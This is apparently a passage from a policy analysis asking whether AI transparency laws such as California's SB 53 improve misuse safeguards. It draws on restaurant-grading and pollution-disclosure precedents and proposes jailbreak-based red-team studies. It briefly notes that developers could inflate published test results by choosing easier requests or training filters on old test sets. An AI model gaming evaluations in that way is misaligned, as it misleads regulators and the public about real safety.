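Fung and colleagues argue that people use new information only if it helps them achieve their own goals, reaches them when they are making a decision, and is easy enough to understand. For ordinary customers, information about misuse safeguards does badly on all three counts. Most victims of misuse would not be customers, so a buyer gains little personally from choosing the safer model. A company's purchasing staff may also never open the system card.

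People who read the disclosures may not understand them. Since 1983, US employers have had to give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals, and one study that Fung and colleagues cite found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents. Many of those workers also could not easily change jobs. An attack success rate is probably harder to interpret than a chemical warning, because it depends on how the developer ran the test. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 well on the amount of disclosure but finds no provision for checking that readers understand what they receive.

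A simple grade can make disclosures understandable if people trust whoever awards it, but it works less well for unfamiliar dangers. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale of terrorist threat, which left millions of people unsure what to do. A colour for "risk of biological misuse" could easily leave customers just as confused.

Publishing exactly how a filter failed may also help readers repeat the attack. Restaurant hygiene reports don't pose this risk, because diners can't use them to make the food more dangerous.

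### Readers who are not customers

Disclosure can still work if a few expert readers act on behalf of everyone else. Journalists can publicise a weak promise, researchers can try to break the released product's safeguards, and investors can ask whether a scandal would damage the company. An insurer could charge a developer with poor safeguards more for cover, although it would struggle to set the price without a history of claims from AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks.

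A company's rivals may be the most attentive readers of its published framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that once one company makes a specific commitment, its competitors find it harder to call such a commitment impractical. But a weak framework can equally encourage rivals to promise less.

A simple model shows how far expert readers can compensate for uninterested customers. Suppose each of *n* readers has a chance *q* of finding and publicising a weakness, and the developer has a chance *d* of fixing it once anyone does. If the readers work independently, the chance that publication leads to a repair is

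*P* = *d* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ].

With 20 readers, *q* at 5 percent and *d* at 30 percent, *P* is about 19 percent. Doubling the number of readers raises it to 26 percent, and adding more can never raise it above 30 percent. Doubling the chance that the developer responds raises it to 38 percent. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a law needs to give developers reasons to respond as well as give critics something to read.

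Publication gives developers some reasons to improve their safeguards. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Leading AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care about safety, so concerns about hiring may influence them more than customer demand does.

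### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

The best-known success story for disclosure is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. Health inspectors had visited restaurants there for years, but diners had rarely seen the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. In January 1998, the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows.

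Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) combined inspection results with tax records and hospital admissions. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B. The grades raised inspection scores by about 5 percent, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

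Inspection scores could have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie relied on the fall in illness in the hospital figures to show that kitchens had become cleaner. Their result was influential. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted grading, and that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the policy debates it identified. Fung and colleagues also used the Los Angeles grades as their model of a successful policy.

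Ho and colleagues then expanded the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found another explanation. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began. Cases were falling across Southern California when grading began, including in counties that had not introduced grades. When the researchers applied the original method to those counties, they found the same apparent effect.

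They also re-estimated the effect in Los Angeles by comparing the county with the rest of Southern California. To allow for general changes in hospital use, they subtracted the difference for other digestive disorders:

effect = (Δ*F*_LA − Δ*F*_SC) − (Δ*D*_LA − Δ*D*_SC).

Here Δ*F* is the change in the logarithm of foodborne admissions, Δ*D* is the same change for other digestive disorders, and SC is the rest of Southern California. With rounded figures, the result is (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01, which is close to zero. Foodborne admissions fell by about 17 percent in both places.

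Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in a reply with the same title. They found that admissions fell markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the policy might have spilled over into neighbouring counties, for example if restaurants there also cleaned up. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

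The health benefit is therefore unproven. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still reasonable evidence that diners noticed the grades. But without the hospital result, it is harder to rule out that scores rose because inspectors were lenient. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, reports evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

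As with restaurant kitchens, buyers cannot see the quality of AI safeguards, but the safeguards lack most of the features that made restaurant grades promising. A diner sees the grade at the door and protects herself by avoiding a dirty restaurant. A public inspector awards the grade on a common scale. SB 53 provides neither an inspector nor a common scale, and the developer writes the report itself.

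In some cities within the county, restaurants received a grade card but could choose whether to display it, and the effects differed only slightly from those where display was compulsory. One explanation is that diners suspect a poor grade when they see no card. Another is that restaurants expected display to become compulsory. A developer that says little about its safeguards faces less suspicion, because there is no standard disclosure whose absence readers would notice.

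### State laws on pollution planning

State laws that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution, such as the one in Massachusetts, are a closer precedent for the duty to write a framework. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied 14 states that adopted such rules in the 1990s, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States.

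Other states had no such rules, so she could compare changes at plants inside and outside the programmes. Plants that had to plan cut their total toxic releases by more than other plants and were more likely to adopt measures that prevented pollution at its source. This is the most encouraging evidence for SB 53, because these laws, like SB 53, left each company to choose its own goals and methods.

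The comparison has limits. Factory managers may simply have learned from planning how to save money on chemicals, whereas stricter classifiers usually cost developers money. The plants could also measure their success in pounds of chemicals released, but developers have no comparable unit for misuse prevented.

The case for AI transparency laws is somewhat better in other respects, because SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow their plans, which Massachusetts did not. Writing a framework could also help before anyone outside the company reads it. For example, staff drafting a description of how the company decides whether its safeguards are adequate might discover that nobody is responsible for checking the output classifier after an update. The company may fix that simply because it would be embarrassing to write down.

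### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987, many US plants have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The law sets no limit on those releases, but reported releases fell substantially after the requirement took effect. Supporters of disclosure often cite the inventory as proof that publicity works.

*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a US Census Bureau working paper, examined this claim at petroleum refineries. Refineries became much cleaner. Disclosure may have contributed, but the paper found strong evidence that the improvement was partly a by-product of conventional limits on other air pollutants. Equipment installed to meet those limits can also capture toxic chemicals. Refineries in states with stricter rules on toxics released less of them for their level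 of activity than refineries elsewhere.

The paper also casts doubt on the idea that investors punished polluters. Earlier studies had found that the shares of dirty companies fell when the data appeared. But all companies reported at the same time, so anything else that moved the market that day could distort the result. After a correction for this, the fall in refiners' shares was no longer significant. The most likely way disclosure helped was through state and local governments using the data.

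That supports one argument for SB 53, that publication gives lawmakers evidence for better rules. But officials could compare refineries because every plant reported pounds of named chemicals, and they could not easily rank developers from ten summaries of ten different tests. Even the inventory was so large and complex that the public needed help with it, and *Information Disclosure Policy*, a study of how states handled the data, describes how some states produced simpler reports and analysis.

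Self-reported improvements may also not be real. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reported emissions with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the readings. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, the digit *d* comes first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30 percent begin with 1 and about 5 percent with 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern, which suggests that plants were not estimating those emissions accurately.

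This also weakens Bennear's study a little, because her measure of pollution came from the same inventory. Her comparison still holds if plants inside and outside the programmes misreported to a similar degree, but it would mislead if the planning laws also changed how carefully plants reported. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another paper on pollution planning, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

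A fall in the number of jailbreaks a developer reports may only mean that its testers spent less time looking. Outsiders can partly check the developer's report by attacking the released model, but they cannot check account monitoring this way, or a safeguard the developer uses only on selected customers.

### The case that mandated disclosure fails

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are among the strongest critics of disclosure laws, which they call a "spectacular failure". They argue that these laws require too much of ordinary people, who receive far more notices than they could ever read, often lack the knowledge to interpret them, and would rather not spend time on the decisions the notices are meant to inform. Lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules because they cost the government little and provoke less opposition than direct regulation.

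They are especially sceptical that simpler notices would solve the problem. According to Ho and colleagues, they once treated the Los Angeles grades as an example of effective simplification, but later expressed doubts about the "sensational" fall in illness. The reanalysis removes much of the best evidence against their position.

Ho and colleagues describe the evidence on disclosure in general as mixed. Report cards on nursing homes led patients to choose better homes, but the effect was very small. One study concluded that report cards on heart surgery left society worse off because hospitals became more selective about which patients they treated. A developer that had to publish its test results could similarly improve those results by choosing easier requests or less skilled testers.

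Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case gives strong reason to doubt that chatbot users will read frameworks and demand better filters, but it is a weaker objection to disclosure to experts. The Midas Project needed only a few people to compare OpenAI's framework with its system card. SB 53 also requires developers to follow what they publish, whereas a credit-card notice or a website's privacy policy usually counts as disclosure whether or not the company follows it.

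Their explanation of why lawmakers like disclosure closely fits California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53. SB 53 may still be useful, but a law's easy passage is not evidence that it will work.

### Have developers kept their promises?

The most direct evidence would be how well developers kept their voluntary commitments before 2026. If they usually kept them, requiring them to publish more commitments might help even without much enforcement, but if they often broke their commitments, the legal duty to comply would matter more.

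Such a record is hard to compile, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. Suppose a framework contains 40 commitments, of which outsiders can check 10, and the company has kept 9 of those. A journalist could accurately report that the company kept 90 percent of its checkable commitments, but outsiders would have confirmed only 9 of the 40 and would not know whether it had kept the 30 they could not check.

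A simple score could also penalise a company for making a more precise promise. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 counted as a clear failure because the company had promised an exact deadline. A developer that promised to run evaluations "regularly" could have been three months late without a recorded breach. A fair study of kept promises therefore has to report how many promises it could not check, and count withdrawn promises separately from kept ones. xAI, for example, never publicly broke its ceiling of one in twenty, but dropped it six months later.

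Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification before SB 53 took effect. The law addresses this problem by requiring companies to publish their reasons for a material change. Even if the reasons are poor, the requirement should at least make future records of such changes easier to compile.

### Before and after January 2026

Comparisons of the periods before and after SB 53 took effect show mixed results. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that companies' frameworks had become more complete but were still weak. OpenAI published more detail, reporting its testers' hours and jailbreaks for GPT-5.3-Codex, while xAI's framework became less specific.

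The institute's index is poorly suited to measuring safeguards alone. According to Stelling and colleagues, it used 33 indicators across six domains and covered many practices beyond frameworks. A company could raise its grade by improving its governance without changing its filters. It could also publish more about its filters without making them any stronger, so the index would need a separate measure of robustness to show that disclosure had led to better safeguards.

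Much of the change also began before the law took effect. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and several companies added safeguards against biological misuse that year.

SB 53 may still have had some influence in 2025. Newsom signed it that September, so companies had three months to prepare, and they could have expected a law like it even earlier. Comparing December 2025 with January 2026 would miss any improvements they made in anticipation.

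### Why the law cannot simply take the credit

Suppose that outside testers needed an average of 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak in leading models in 2025 and 60 hours in 2026. The increase alone would not show that SB 53, which took effect between the two tests, had led to better safeguards, because at least four other things changed over the same period.

| Other possible cause | How it could improve safeguards without SB 53 |
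|---|---|
| Stronger models | Developers' own policies call for more protection once a model may be dangerous, as OpenAI decided in February 2026 for cyberattacks |
| Commercial motives | Banks, public bodies and other large customers do not want a supplier involved in a scandal |
| European rules | Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must supply a framework to its AI Office |
| Public incidents | The GTG-1002 campaign and the attack on Hugging Face gave developers new reasons to invest in monitoring |

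These causes also affect one another. A stronger model makes an incident more likely, an incident brings more political attention, and a company may respond by improving its safeguards before a regulator asks. Listing the causes and giving each an equal share of the credit therefore wouldn't show how much each contributed.

A comparison group would help. If the time needed to jailbreak models from developers the law doesn't cover rose from 10 hours to 25, the threefold increase at covered companies would be only 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 times as large, an extra improvement of 20 percent instead of 200 percent. But the two groups have to be similar apart from the law. Smaller developers usually have weaker models, so they may not yet need strong biological safeguards. Using them as a comparison could repeat the mistake in the restaurant study, where the rest of California was a poor match for a region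 recovering from an outbreak.

Spillovers could cause the opposite error. A small developer might copy OpenAI's published safeguards or hire one of its engineers. The law would then have improved safeguards at both companies, but the comparison would make it look ineffective.

### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would measure safeguards rather than attacks. When Ho and colleagues planned a randomised trial of restaurant grading in Seattle, they found that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20 percent effect would have been very hard to detect. Mass-casualty attacks using AI are far rarer than food poisoning, so a study that counted them might never produce a conclusive result.

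The researchers could instead hire the same pool of skilled testers each quarter and assign them to models at random. The testers would use ordinary accounts so that developers could not give them special treatment. The researchers would record how many hours each team needed to find a universal jailbreak and how often the safeguards refused harmless questions. They would keep some test requests the same to allow comparison, and add new ones to check whether developers had merely trained their filters on the old set.

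SB 53 offers a useful comparison within each company. It covers expert-level help with biological weapons but leaves out most ordinary fraud. Let *W* be the factor by which the time to jailbreak weapons safeguards has grown, and *S* the same factor for safeguards against scams. The law's estimated effect would be

(*W*_covered / *S*_covered) / (*W*_other / *S*_other).

Suppose *W* is 3 and *S* is 2 at covered companies, while at other developers *W* is 1.5 and *S* is 1.2. The estimate is 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, so weapons safeguards at covered companies improved 20 percent more than the other trends would predict. This method removes any change that affects all of a company's safeguards equally, such as a larger security budget, but not a change that affects only weapons safeguards at leading companies, such as models becoming better at biology. The researchers would therefore need to compare models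 with similar biological capabilities, even if the smaller developer released its model a year later.

The effects of European rules are harder to separate because the rules cover many of the same companies and catastrophic risks. New York could help by introducing a reporting requirement in stages. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel used a similar opportunity when the government expanded the list of chemicals that plants had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory. Companies had not chosen the timing, so the researchers could study how they responded to a new duty to disclose.

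DIGIT, New York's AI office, could test whether publication improves safeguards if it used its rulemaking power to make six large developers publish standard test results for four kinds of misuse safeguard. In the first year, each developer would publish results for two kinds, chosen at random, and give DIGIT the other results privately. This would produce 12 published results and 12 private ones, all from companies under the same European rules and commercial pressures. If publication works, the safeguards with published results should improve more than the others.

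The sample would still be small. If the logarithm of jailbreaking time had a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be

0.8 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 0.33.

A study usually has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. Here, that means safeguards would have to take about 2.5 times as long to break. Researchers could detect a smaller effect by measuring each safeguard before and after the change. Improvements could also spread within a company, since a classifier built for one kind of misuse may help with another, which would make publication look less effective than it was.

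This experiment would test the effect of publication, not the effect of the duty to follow a framework. To study that duty, researchers would need to know which promises companies had kept, and Illinois's audits will not start to provide that information until 2028.

Measuring the baseline is more urgent. Researchers can keep a copy of an old framework, but they usually cannot test last year's product, because the developer has changed the filters around the model or retired the model. Independent researchers can already no longer measure how robust most 2025 safeguards were. To judge what New York's law adds, someone would have to test the current safeguards before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
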